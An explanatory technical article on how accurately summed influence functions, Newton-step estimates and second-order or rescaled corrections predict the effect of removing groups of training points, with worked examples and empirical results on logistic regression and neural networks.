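# Group influence: how accurately influence functions predict the effect of removing many training points

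## What does group influence estimate, and why can adding up single points go wrong?

Group influence estimates how a trained machine-learning model would differ if its training data had lacked a particular set of examples. It extends the influence function, which the statisticians Jaeckel and Hampel introduced in the early 1970s to measure how strongly a statistical estimate depends on individual observations. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) and used it to find the individual training examples most responsible for a prediction.

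Many practical questions concern whole batches of training examples. For instance, an engineer may suspect that the examples from one supplier or crowdworker are mislabeled, such as a photograph of a car labeled "truck", or poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted or altered them to change the model's behavior. The engineer then wants to know what the model would be without that batch. Retraining without it gives the answer, but checking hundreds of batches this way requires hundreds of training runs.

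When there is no particular group of points to test, refitting without each possible group is infeasible. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households. Broderick and co-authors had shown earlier that dropping 15 of those households reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant. Refitting the analysis without each possible set of 16 households, at one second per fit, would take over 10⁴⁶ years.

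### The actual group effect

Training a model means choosing its parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions, to minimize a loss. The loss sums one term ℓᵢ(θ) for each training point i, which measures how badly the model predicts that point. Most practitioners also add a penalty on large parameters, which the loss here includes.

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the vector of slopes of point i's loss, one per parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss at the trained parameters. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. At those values, the gradients of all the terms in the loss add up to zero, because otherwise a small move would still lower the loss.

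Let θ be the trained parameters, θ′ the parameters after retraining without the group, and f a quantity of interest, such as the loss on one test example. The actual group effect is

f(θ′) − f(θ).

If f is a test loss, a positive effect means the model does worse without the group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) try to predict the effect of removing groups of up to a quarter of the training data.

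### The influence estimate

The estimate starts from a gentler change than deletion. Give every point in the group the weight 1 − t and every other point the weight 1. At t = 0 this is the original training problem, and at t = 1 the group is gone. Write θ(t) for the best parameters in between. The weighted gradients must cancel at every t:

(sum of all gradients at θ(t)) − t · (sum of the group's gradients at θ(t)) = 0.

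Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives

H · dθ/dt − g = 0, and so dθ/dt = H⁻¹g,

where g is the sum of the group's gradients at the trained parameters. This is the exact rate at which the parameters start to move as the group's weight shrinks. The influence estimate extrapolates that initial rate in a straight line to t = 1, which puts the total change in the parameters at H⁻¹g. A second straight-line approximation converts the change in parameters into a change in f:

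influence estimate = ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) treat these two approximations separately in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, because either can fail while the other holds. In the worked examples below, f is the parameter itself, so the second approximation is exact and any error comes from the first.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty meets these conditions. Neural networks often do not, because their Hessian can be singular or their loss can curve downward in some directions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points this out and replaces the Hessian with a damped approximation that is always invertible.

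In the formula, only g depends on the group, and g is a sum over the group's members. The estimate for a group is therefore the sum of the estimates for its members, hence the name summed influence. This additivity reduces the computation needed. For n training points and p parameters, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which Koh and Liang avoid by approximating the vector H⁻¹∇f directly. The estimate for any training point is then the dot product of that vector with the point's gradient, and the estimate for any group is the sum of its members' dot products. Additivity also means that the 50 points with the largest predicted joint effect can be found by sorting the individual estimates and taking the top 50.

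The one restriction is that the quantity f must stay the same across groups. If f is the loss on the removed points, it changes with the group, so Koh and colleagues recompute the estimate for each one.

The actual effects of retraining do not add up this way. Heo and colleagues trace additivity to the first-order approximation and give the example of two near-duplicates, whose joint effect a sum of separate scores cannot capture. The estimate also leaves out a second-order term, which matters more for larger groups. According to Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, the coefficient of that term is of order 1/n² for a single point and k²/n² for a group of k points, where n is the number of training points. That is a hundred-millionth for one point in 10,000 and a sixteenth for a quarter of the data.

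### The Newton step estimate

Removing a group changes both the slope of the training loss at the old parameters and its curvature. The influence estimate accounts only for the change in slope.

Since all the gradients cancel at θ, the loss of the remaining data has gradient −g there. Its Hessian is H − H_S, where H_S is the part of the curvature that the group supplied. Newton's method fits a quadratic to a loss at the current parameters and jumps to the bottom of that quadratic. One such jump, on the remaining data, changes the parameters by

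(H − H_S)⁻¹ g.

This is the Newton step estimate, which uses the same gradients as summed influence and differs only in the matrix. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. That description is nearly right for one point among thousands, but when a large group is removed, H still includes the resistance of the removed points, so the summed influence estimate is too small.

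When the loss is a squared error, the fitted quadratic equals the loss, so moving to the quadratic's minimum gives exactly the retrained parameters. With other losses, some error remains because the curvature changes between the original and retrained parameters. Koh and colleagues bound that error and show it depends only on third and higher derivatives.

The Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group, while summed influence reuses one inverse for all of them. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) gives this as the reason that practitioners rarely use the Newton step at scale. The Newton step also isn't additive, so it doesn't allow the quick search by sorting.

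### A first example: twenty outliers in a mean

Suppose a dataset has 100 numbers, of which 80 are 0 and 20 are 10. Their mean, 2, is also a trained model with one parameter θ, since it minimizes the sum of the losses ½(θ − y)² over the numbers y. Removing the 20 tens changes the mean to 0, so the actual group effect is −2.

Each outlier has the gradient θ − y = 2 − 10 = −8, so the gradients of the 20 outliers sum to −160. Each of the 100 points contributes a curvature of 1, so H = 100. Adding up the single-point influences therefore gives a predicted change in θ of −160/100 = −1.6, which is a fifth smaller in size than the true change of −2. The Newton step gives the correct change because it divides by the curvature of the 80 remaining points, and −160/80 = −2.

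More accurate one-point estimates would barely help. Removing a single outlier and recomputing the mean changes it by −0.0808, while the influence estimate is −0.08. Multiplying the exact change by twenty still gives only −1.62.

### A second example: a cluster of bad points

An error of a fifth is tolerable if it is about the same for every group, because the groups would still be in the right order. The next example shows that the error can differ between groups.

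We can fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to twenty points by least squares. Ten clean points are at x = 1, y = 1, and ten bad points are at x = 3, y = −3. The clean points alone would give a slope of 1. The bad points dominate the fit because they lie farther from the origin, so the slope for all twenty points is (10 − 90)/(10 + 90) = −0.8.

Removing the bad points raises the slope from −0.8 to 1, so their actual group effect is +1.8. Removing the clean points lowers the slope from −0.8 to −1, an effect of −0.2, which is one-ninth the size.

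With the loss ½(y − θx)², the gradient of one point is x(θx − y). This is 3 × (−2.4 + 3) = 1.8 for a bad point and 1 × (−0.8 − 1) = −1.8 for a clean point. The Hessian is the sum of all the x², which is 100. Dividing each group's summed gradient by the Hessian gives a summed influence of +0.18 for the bad group and −0.18 for the clean group, so by this measure the two groups are equally important.

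The tie occurs whenever a dataset is split into two groups and there is no penalty term. All the gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the two groups' summed influences are equal and opposite, however much their actual effects differ in size. The same is true of the mean, where removing the 80 zeros would raise it by 8, but summed influence predicts a rise of 1.6.

Checking how well the line fits each point would mislead the engineer further. The line misses each clean point by 1.8 and each bad point by only 0.6, because the bad points have pulled it toward themselves, an effect statisticians call masking.

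Removing the bad points a few at a time shows where the straight-line extrapolation breaks down.

| Bad points removed | Slope after refitting | Actual change | Summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.780 | +0.020 | +0.018 |
| 5 | −0.636 | +0.164 | +0.090 |
| 8 | −0.286 | +0.514 | +0.144 |
| 9 | +0.053 | +0.853 | +0.162 |
| 10 | +1.000 | +1.800 | +0.180 |

More than half of the total change comes from removing the last bad point. While that point remains, it pulls the line down almost as strongly as the ten clean points together pull it up (its curvature is 9 and theirs is 10).

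### Leverage and the formula for identical copies

The size of the gap depends on leverage. A training point's leverage h is the fraction of the curvature in its own direction that comes from that point, and it lies between 0 and 1. In linear regression, h equals xᵀH⁻¹x. Each bad point here has h = 9/100 = 0.09, and each clean point has h = 1/100 = 0.01.

For c identical copies of a point, removal takes away the fraction ch of the curvature in that direction and leaves 1 − ch. The Newton step divides the same gradient by this smaller curvature, so

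Newton step estimate = summed influence / (1 − ch).

For the bad points, ch = 0.9, so the factor is 1/0.1 = 10 and 0.18 becomes 1.8. For the clean points, ch = 0.1, so the factor is 1/0.9 and −0.18 becomes −0.2. Both results are exact because the loss is a squared error.

Koh and colleagues prove this relation for the test prediction of margin-based classifiers, which include logistic regression. For these classifiers, leverage also depends on how sharply the loss curves at the point. In logistic regression, the leverage is q(1 − q)·xᵀH⁻¹x, where q is the predicted probability, so a point that the model classifies with near certainty has little leverage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, state the result for linear regression as a ratio. Removing all c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. In the example, the ratio is 10 × 0.91/0.1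 = 91, while adding up the single-point effects would give 10. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, where the copies supply all the curvature in their direction and no other data constrains the model in that direction.

A penalty on large parameters limits the error because it adds curvature that remains when points are removed. Adding the penalty ½λθ² with λ = 10 to the example raises H to 110 and cuts the factor for the bad points from 10 to 5.5.

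Even a single point can have enough leverage to matter when a model has many parameters. The leverages of all the training points add up to at most the number of parameters, so their average can be substantial when the number of parameters is not far below the number of points. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, added a mislabeled image to a dataset of 9,600 images and trained a logistic regression with 2,048 features to tell trucks from cars. The influence estimate tended to understate how much removing that image changed the prediction.

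Real clusters seldom consist of exact copies, but the same mechanism operates among similar points. Hu and colleagues derive the exact effect of removing any group in linear regression. Their formula includes each point's own leverage and a cross-leverage xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ for every pair, which measures how much the two points constrain the model in the same direction. Summed influence ignores both. If all the cross-leverages are zero, correcting each point for its own leverage makes the sum exact. Otherwise, the joint effect can far exceed the sum or fall short of it. For example, two points may each raise a prediction when removed alone, yet raise it less when removed together than one of them does by itself.

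How often this changes the ranking of groups depends on how much the factor 1/(1 − ch) varies between them. Koh and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to make it vary as much as possible, with repeated points on two perpendicular axes at different distances from the origin. In that dataset, a group with a low summed influence could have a high Newton step estimate, but in their experiments on real data the sums ranked groups far more reliably.

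## How well do summed influence scores predict the effect of removing a large group?

In the line-fitting example, summed influence rates two groups as equally important, although removing one has nine times the effect of removing the other. To test how often such errors occur with real data, Koh and colleagues removed thousands of groups and retrained without each one.

### The test on five datasets

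They trained logistic regression models with a penalty on large parameters, and used cross-validation to choose the strength of the penalty.

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam email | 4,137 | 3,391 | 96.4% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
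| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 330 | 67.8% |

For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups, which held between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Most were coherent groups, because the aim was to make the approximation as bad as possible. There were seven kinds:

- points with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
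- points from the same cluster of feature values
- points from the same cluster of gradients
- random points from one class
- random points from the whole dataset, for comparison
- points with large positive influence on the loss of a particular test point
- points with large negative influence on that loss

Koh and colleagues used each of the first five methods to form 100 groups of evenly spaced sizes. They repeated the last two methods for six test points, three chosen at random and three with the highest loss, which added 1,200 groups.

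They then compared the changes predicted by summed influence with the actual changes after retraining, for three quantities. The test prediction is the model's raw score for a test point, θᵀx. The test loss measures how wrong that prediction is. The self-loss is the total loss on the removed points, so its change shows how much worse the model predicts a group it hasn't trained on.

### Good rankings, estimates that are too small

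Across the datasets and the three quantities, the rank correlation between summed influence and the actual group effect was between 0.89 and 0.99. Summed influence predicted the size of the effect much less accurately. It usually had the right sign but was too small, often by a wide margin. Koh and colleagues suggest treating it as an approximate lower bound on the size of the effect.

The exception is a group whose removal lowers the test loss. The estimate can then be too large, because the loss is curved and the influence estimate is linear. Suppose the model gives a test point even odds, so its logistic loss is 0.69. Removing a group moves the point's score by 2, but summed influence predicts a move of 1.6. The loss has a slope of one half at even odds, so the predicted change in loss is 0.8 in either direction. The loss actually rises by 1.43 if the score moves toward the wrong class,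 but falls by only 0.57 if it moves toward the right class, so the estimate is too small in the first case and too large in the second.

An engineer can avoid this second error by using influence to estimate the new parameters and then computing the test loss at those parameters. Koh and colleagues found that this barely improved estimates of the self-loss. They recommend the Newton step for estimating self-loss in leave-one-out cross-validation.

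### Groups that arise naturally

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that they had not constructed. The labels in CDR come from 28 labeling functions, which are simple rules derived from annotators' written explanations. Each rule can assign only one label, either positive or negative, and otherwise abstains. They treated the examples that each rule labeled as one group, and found a rank correlation of 1 between summed influence and the actual effect of removing each group on test loss.

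Rules that labeled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Class balance probably accounts for part of this. If a rule gives only positive labels, removing it leaves fewer positive examples, which hurts the model on positive test cases and helps it on negative ones.

The second case was MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs for which 380 crowdworkers wrote the second sentence. The task is to decide whether the two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. The rank correlation between the summed influence of each worker's examples and the actual effect of removing them was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text. The model was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors. Its accuracy was only 50.4%, compared with 64.7% for the dataset's neural network baseline.

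One worker wrote 35,000 of the examples and had a large negative influence on test loss. This influence predicts a lower loss after removing those examples, and Koh and colleagues accordingly describe the worker as hurting overall performance. In another version of their paper, they report that retraining without those examples made performance worse. These accounts conflict, so this is poor evidence that summed influence correctly predicts whether removing a group this large raises or lowers the loss.

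### How much of the ranking comes from group size?

The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 are calculated across groups that differ in size by up to a factor of 100. Removing more points usually changes a model more, so size alone could put many groups in roughly the right order. This matters most for the self-loss, which is summed over the removed points and never falls when they are removed.

A rough ordering is enough for a high rank correlation. Suppose the groups fall into m classes, with the same number of groups in each. If an estimate puts the classes in the right order but orders the groups within each class at random, the rank correlation is about 1 − 1/m². That is 0.75 for two classes, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for four. An estimate that only separates small, medium and large effects would therefore reach the bottom of the reported range.

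A group's size can't predict whether removing the group will raise or lower a test prediction. But many of the groups came from the two extremes of predicted influence on a test point, and an estimate that gets only the signs of the effects right scores 0.75 if half the effects are positive and half are negative.

Koh and colleagues did address a related problem. A large group has to include points from farther down the influence ranking, so its average influence tends to be lower than a small group's. To offset this, they drew some small groups from the very top of the ranking and others from farther down. But they report no correlations for groups of equal size. Their paper's three NeurIPS reviewers did not ask for any, and the meta-review lists other concerns, such as whether the results apply to non-convex models.

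The natural groups offer a partial check on whether group size explains these correlations. In MultiNLI, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so size can't explain much of the 0.77 to 0.86 correlation. In CDR, the magnitude of a rule's influence closely tracked the number of examples it labeled, so size may explain much of the perfect correlation. For an engineer comparing batches of similar size, the MultiNLI figures are probably the better guide, although they come from a single weak model.

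### Where the error comes from

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues split the error in two, with the Newton step estimate as the halfway point:

actual effect − influence = (actual effect − Newton step) + (Newton step − influence).

They prove that the first part is at most

C · n · k² / (σ_min + λ)³,

where k is the number of removed points and λ is the strength of the penalty. The smallest curvature of the unpenalized training loss in any direction is σ_min, and C depends on how steep the losses are and how fast their curvature changes. With a weak penalty this limit can be enormous, but the error they measured was small. On Enron, Dogfish and CDR the Newton step closely matched retraining, and on Diabetes it was somewhat less accurate. Most of the error in summed influence therefore came from the second part, which is the change in curvature that influence ignores.

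For a test prediction, the second part equals

xᵀ H^(−1/2) D(w) H^(−1/2) g, with D(w) = (I − M)⁻¹ − I and M = H^(−1/2) H_S H^(−1/2).

Here x is the test point, w denotes the removed group and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M extends leverage from one point to a group, and its eigenvalues are the fractions of the curvature that the group supplies in different directions. In a direction where that fraction is s, the error matrix D(w) multiplies by s/(1 − s). For the ten bad points in the line-fitting example, s is 0.9, so the correction is 9 times the summed influence.

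If a group supplies the same fraction of the curvature in every direction, the error matrix D(w) only rescales the estimate. This is nearly true of a random quarter of a large dataset when the penalty is weak. Summed influence underestimates the effect of removing that quarter by about a quarter, but it does so for every random quarter, so the ranking among them barely changes. A coherent group may supply most of the curvature in one direction and little in another, in which case D(w) changes both the direction and the size of the predicted parameter change.

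The self-loss is the easiest case to analyze. The gradient of the group's loss is g itself, so the influence estimate is gᵀH⁻¹g. This can't be negative, and the correction for curvature can only add to it. Koh and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that depend on third derivatives,

influence ≤ actual effect ≤ (1 + 3r/2 + r²/2) × influence, where r = σ_max/λ

and σ_max is the largest curvature of the unpenalized training loss in any direction. On a graph of predicted against actual effects, every group must lie between two straight lines through the origin, a region they call a cone.

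A strong penalty makes the cone narrow, which limits how wrong the ranking can be. If λ equals σ_max, the actual effect is at most 3 times the estimate. If λ is a hundredth of σ_max, the limit is 5,151 times the estimate, which permits almost any ranking. The penalties in the experiments were small compared with σ_max, but the groups still lay close to a line inside the cone. So the bound explains why the self-loss estimates are too small, but not why they rank the groups so well. When Koh and colleagues increased the penalty, the rank correlation generally rose, which fits the theory.

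### Two ways to make summed influence fail

No such cone exists for test predictions in general, because D(w) can turn the predicted parameter change toward or away from the test point. Suppose the influence estimate is a change of 1 in each of two directions, and the group supplies 90% of the curvature in the first direction and 10% in the second. The Newton step multiplies the first change by 10 and the second by 1.11. For a test point at x = (1, −2), summed influence predicts a change of 1 − 2 = −1, while the Newton step predicts 10 − 2.22 = +7.78.

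Koh and colleagues produced the same failure with 120 synthetic points in 60 dimensions. They computed both estimates for every pair of points and kept the 120 pairs whose two predicted moves differed most in direction. They then solved for a test point at which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Because they deliberately chose both the groups and the test point, the result proves that the failure is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

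The other counterexample, with repeated points on two perpendicular axes, does not depend on a change of direction. Every group consists of copies of one point, so summed influence has the right sign and is never too large. The ranking still fails because the groups form two lines with different slopes, one for each axis.

### Why the Newton step is more accurate

In the experiments, the Newton step was much closer to retraining than summed influence was, but the bound of Koh and colleagues is too loose to explain why. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) estimate how bounds of this kind behave at the penalty strength that gives the best predictions. For d features, the bound is then about k²n/d², which grows with the dataset even though the actual error shrinks.

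Earlier proofs require a minimum curvature at every possible parameter value. This is a problem for logistic loss, which flattens out as the parameters get large, so only the penalty provides curvature far from the solution. Rubinstein and Hopkins require enough curvature only near the endpoint of the Newton step, but they also require that the curvature change slowly along the step.

They apply this result to logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, where they can calculate how the errors grow. The rates below are for the length of the error in the parameters, for an average random group of k points and for the group of k points with the largest error. These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

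| Removed group | Newton step error | Difference between Newton step and influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd/n² | √(kd)·(k + d)/n² |
| Worst case | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

The rates for random groups follow from a few approximate sizes:

1. The gradients of k random points partly cancel, and their sum has length about √(kd).
2. The Hessian is of order n, so the Newton step has length about √(kd)/n.
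3. The Newton step's error comes from the change in curvature along the step and grows with the square of its length, which gives kd/n².
4. The difference between the two estimates is roughly the step's length times the largest fraction of curvature that the group supplies in any direction. That fraction is about (k + d)/n, because k points contribute about k in every direction and a single point contributes about d in its own.

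In the worst case, the gradients line up instead of canceling, so their sum can reach a length of about k + √(kd). The same steps then give the second row of the table.

For random groups, the difference divided by the Newton step's error is √(k/d) + √(d/k), so the Newton step's advantage grows as k rises above d or falls below it. With 100 features, ignoring constants, the ratio is 2 for 100 removed points and about 5 for 4. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed random points from a synthetic dataset and from a set of movie reviews, the Newton step was substantially more accurate than influence, especially for larger removals.

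For worst-case groups, the Newton step's advantage still grows as √(d/k) when the number of features, d, is far larger than the number of removed points, k. When k is well above d, both quantities in the table are of order k²/n² and the proven advantage disappears. The Newton step could still be better by a constant factor, and the worst group for one method may not be the worst for the other. Large coherent groups often have many more points than the model has features, so for them the evidence for the Newton step comes mainly from the experiments of Koh and colleagues.

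The theorem also assumes that k and d are both far below √n, but the experiments of Koh and colleagues are well outside that range. For Diabetes, √n is about 141, while the dataset has 127 features and the largest groups have 5,000 points. In the other four datasets, the number of features exceeds √n. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that their rates for random groups hold for groups as large as a constant fraction of n, but have not proved it.

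Even that extension would not explain the high rank correlations at 25% removal, because the theorem limits only the length of the parameter error, not its direction. If every group's estimate were exactly half the actual effect, the error would be large but the rank correlation would be perfect. Koh and colleagues suspect that real datasets share some statistical property that keeps the rankings accurate, but they do not identify one.

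## Do second-order and Newton-based corrections give better estimates?

The Newton step usually predicts the result of retraining much more accurately than summed influence does, but it requires a different Hessian for every group. Researchers have therefore looked for corrections that achieve some of its accuracy using the original model's Hessian.

### Second-order group influence

Basu and colleagues start from a different reweighting. Let p = k/n be the group's share of the training points. Each point in the group gets the weight 1 + ε, and every other point gets the weight 1 − εp/(1 − p), so the weights add up to n. At ε = −1, the group's points have weight zero and the other points all have weight 1/(1 − p), which gives the same trained model as a weight of 1.

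They write the best parameters as θ + εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ + … and require the weighted gradients to cancel at every ε. Collecting the terms in ε and then in ε², and ignoring third derivatives of the loss, gives

θ₁ = −H⁻¹g / (1 − p) and θ₂ = (pI − H⁻¹H_S) θ₁ / (1 − p).

Removal means ε = −1, so the predicted change in the parameters is −θ₁ + θ₂, or

second-order group influence = [(1 − 2p)I + H⁻¹H_S] H⁻¹g / (1 − p)².

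This agrees with the expanded formula in their paper, but the signs in their main theorem's sum, θ₁ + θ₂, are for ε = +1, which doubles the group's weight. For the ten bad points in the line-fitting example, p is 0.5, H⁻¹H_S is 0.9 and H⁻¹g is 0.18. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.18/0.25 = 0.648, compared with 0.18 for summed influence and an actual change of 1.8.

The remaining error comes from cutting the series short. In a direction where the group supplies the fraction s of the curvature, the full series for a squared-error loss is

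H⁻¹g/(1 − p) × (1 + r + r² + …), with r = (s − p)/(1 − p).

This series adds up to the Newton step when r is between −1 and 1. A large random group's share of the curvature is about the same as its share of the points, so r is close to zero and two terms are enough. For the bad points, r is 0.8, and it would take eleven terms to come within 10% of the actual change.

The second-order estimate can have the wrong sign if the group contains more than half of the data. For example, if a group has 60% of the points but only 10% of the curvature in some direction, the Newton step multiplies the influence estimate in that direction by 1.11, while the second-order formula multiplies it by −0.63.

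### Tests on logistic regression

Basu and colleagues tested their estimate on MNIST and on 10,000 synthetic points with five features. They removed groups containing 1.6% to 60% of the training data and looked mainly at the effect on the loss for a misclassified test point. They then measured the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 when a plot of one against the other is a rising straight line.

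The second-order estimate raised the correlation only slightly for small random groups, but almost always by more than 40% for random groups containing more than 36% of MNIST. For coherent groups, which contained images of a single digit, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

Each correlation covers groups of a single size, and the factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for all of them, so it can't change their ranking or their correlation with retraining. The gain must therefore come from the Hessian term, H_S.

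Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the reported gains imply that summed influence had a correlation of at most 0.71 for those random groups, where the gain was 40%, and at most 0.87 for the coherent groups. Koh and colleagues reported rank correlations of at least 0.89, but they pooled groups of very different sizes. The lower figures are consistent with group size accounting for part of those high correlations, although Basu and colleagues also removed larger groups and used a different measure of correlation.

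The extra accuracy takes fairly little extra computation. On MNIST, the average running time rose from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds. Basu and colleagues did not compare their estimate with the Newton step. With an iterative solver, both methods need about one solve per group, so their estimate may save little computation over the Newton step unless the inverse of H is already available.

### Rescaled influence functions

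The second-order estimate isn't additive, so an engineer can't find its most influential group by sorting individual scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins keep additivity by computing a Newton step for each point separately and adding the results. In logistic regression, this only means dividing each point's influence estimate by 1 − h, as in the formula for identical copies with c = 1. The rescaled influence function is therefore

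sum over the group of (influence estimate of point i) / (1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the point's leverage. This needs no new matrix inversion.

They compared it with retraining on five classification tasks:

- cats and dogs
- trucks and cars
- dogs and fish
- spam and ordinary email
- natural and artificial sounds

Each model was a logistic regression with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training points. The removed groups, some random and some coherent, held between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Summed influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. The rescaled estimates were close to both the Newton step and retraining in nearly every case, with larger errors on the sound data.

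On the cats and dogs data, summed influence also ranked the groups incorrectly, because its error depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins had chosen each group. This failure occurred on real data, whereas Koh and colleagues had to construct synthetic data to produce one. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why summed influence usually ranks groups well. If most points have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every estimate by about the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. This explanation is convincing for the small groups in their experiments, but it can't fully explain the results of Koh and colleagues for groups of up to a quarter of the data, where interactions between the removed points also matter.

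The rescaled sum leaves out those interactions. Each bad point in the line-fitting example has leverage 0.09, so the estimate for all ten is 0.18/0.91 = 0.198. Each correction accounts for the loss of one point's curvature as if the other nine bad points were still in the data.

The theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins reflects this limit, since it bounds the gap between the rescaled sum and the Newton step only for groups of up to 1/(2δC) points. For linear models, δ is the largest cross-leverage between two different points, and C is the largest value of 1/(1 − h). In the example, two bad points have a cross-leverage of 0.09, so the theorem covers groups of at most five points. For random data with many features, the cross-leverages are tiny, so the theorem covers much larger groups.

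Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) multiply the rescaled sum by n/(n − k) to obtain the doubly rescaled influence function. Removing a random group of k points reduces the curvature in every direction by a fraction of about k/n, and the extra factor compensates for this. Their theory for logistic regression with Gaussian features predicts that the factor matters most when k is larger than the number of features. When they removed random points from synthetic data and movie reviews, the doubly rescaled version and the Newton step were much more accurate than summed influence and the singly rescaled version.

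The factor depends only on group size, so it can't improve the ranking of equal-sized groups. It also gives a coherent group the same correction as a random group of the same size, as the line-fitting example shows.

| Estimate of the change in slope | Ten bad points | Ten clean points |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | +1.800 | −0.200 |
| Newton step | +1.800 | −0.200 |
| Second-order group influence | +0.648 | −0.072 |
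| Doubly rescaled influence | +0.396 | −0.364 |
| Rescaled influence | +0.198 | −0.182 |
| Summed influence | +0.180 | −0.180 |

Second-order group influence gets the ratio between the two groups exactly right here, but only because each group holds half of the points.

### Correcting for the curvature of the measured quantity

The corrections so far improve the predicted change in the parameters. Heo and colleagues leave that prediction at δ = H⁻¹g and improve the conversion from parameters to the quantity f. Their interaction-aware influence function is

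∇f(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is summed influence. The second expands into a sum over pairs of points in the group. When f is a test loss, a pair's contribution is usually positive if the two points are similar and share a label, and negative if they are similar but have different labels.

In the error formula of Koh and colleagues, the curvature of f is a separate source of error. A test prediction θᵀx is linear in the parameters, so H_f is zero and the new term vanishes. The gap between the Newton step and summed influence then depends on the curvature of the training loss, through the error matrix D(w). If the group contributes almost no curvature to that loss, D(w) is close to zero, but a curved f can still make summed influence inaccurate.

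The new term helps in the earlier example of a test point with even odds, whose score moved by 2 instead of the predicted 1.6. The second derivative of the loss is ¼ at even odds, so the term adds ½ × ¼ × 1.6² = 0.32 to the predicted change in loss.

| Direction of the move | Actual change in loss | Summed influence | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the wrong class | +1.43 | +0.80 | +1.12 |
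| Toward the right class | −0.57 | −0.80 | −0.48 |

The new term doesn't help with the ten bad points. Suppose f is the squared-error loss ½(1 − θ)² on a new clean point at x = 1, y = 1. Removing the bad points lowers this loss from 1.62 to 0. Summed influence predicts a change of −1.8 × 0.18 = −0.324, and adding the new term changes the prediction to −0.308, slightly farther from the actual −1.62. The main error is in the estimated parameter change, δ = 0.18. Replacing it with the second-order estimate of 0.648 in the same formula gives −0.956.

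Heo and colleagues argue that summed influence underestimates the effect of removing similar points because it leaves out their pairwise term. That can't be the whole explanation, since summed influence also underestimates the effect on test predictions, where the term is zero.

### Neural networks

These derivations are less secure for neural networks, where retraining may lead to a different minimum.

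Basu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and removed groups of 10% to 50% of the data. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to stabilize it. Second-order group influence was only marginally better than summed influence. Both underestimated the effect of removing the groups, and neither correlated significantly with the effect measured by retraining.

Heo and colleagues obtained better results with smaller groups. They tested six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression on MNIST, fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. To form a coherent group, they picked a random training point and added the points for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Each combination had 50 groups of equal size, so differences in size could not inflate the correlations.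 The groups had 400 points, or 100 for the smallest dataset. In the image datasets, each group was less than 1% of the training images.

The quantity being predicted was the average loss on held-out data. The rank correlation between summed influence and retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Interaction-aware influence had the highest correlation in all six combinations, up to 0.67 higher than that of summed influence.

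Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to summed influence gave unstable results. Adding it to interaction-aware influence either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation. Heo and colleagues attribute this to a network's parameters not depending smoothly on the weights on the training points. The two corrections complement each other in the line-fitting example, but these results give little reason to combine them for neural networks.

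Measuring the effect on held-out loss may have favored the interaction term. Training brings the parameters close to a minimum of the average loss, so the slope of the held-out loss is probably small there and its curvature matters more. The slope is often larger for the loss on one test example, so the interaction term could help less. Heo and colleagues also didn't compare their method with computing the loss at the predicted parameters, which accounts for the same curvature.

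They tested a larger model only indirectly, by choosing 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, below the 63.0 for random examples. A selection that also used the interaction term to avoid redundant examples scored 66.9. This supports accounting for redundancy, but it doesn't measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing a group.

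### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work on neural networks evaluates influence estimates on random subsets. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which researchers compute for a test example as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence estimates of the points in the subset.
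4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs.

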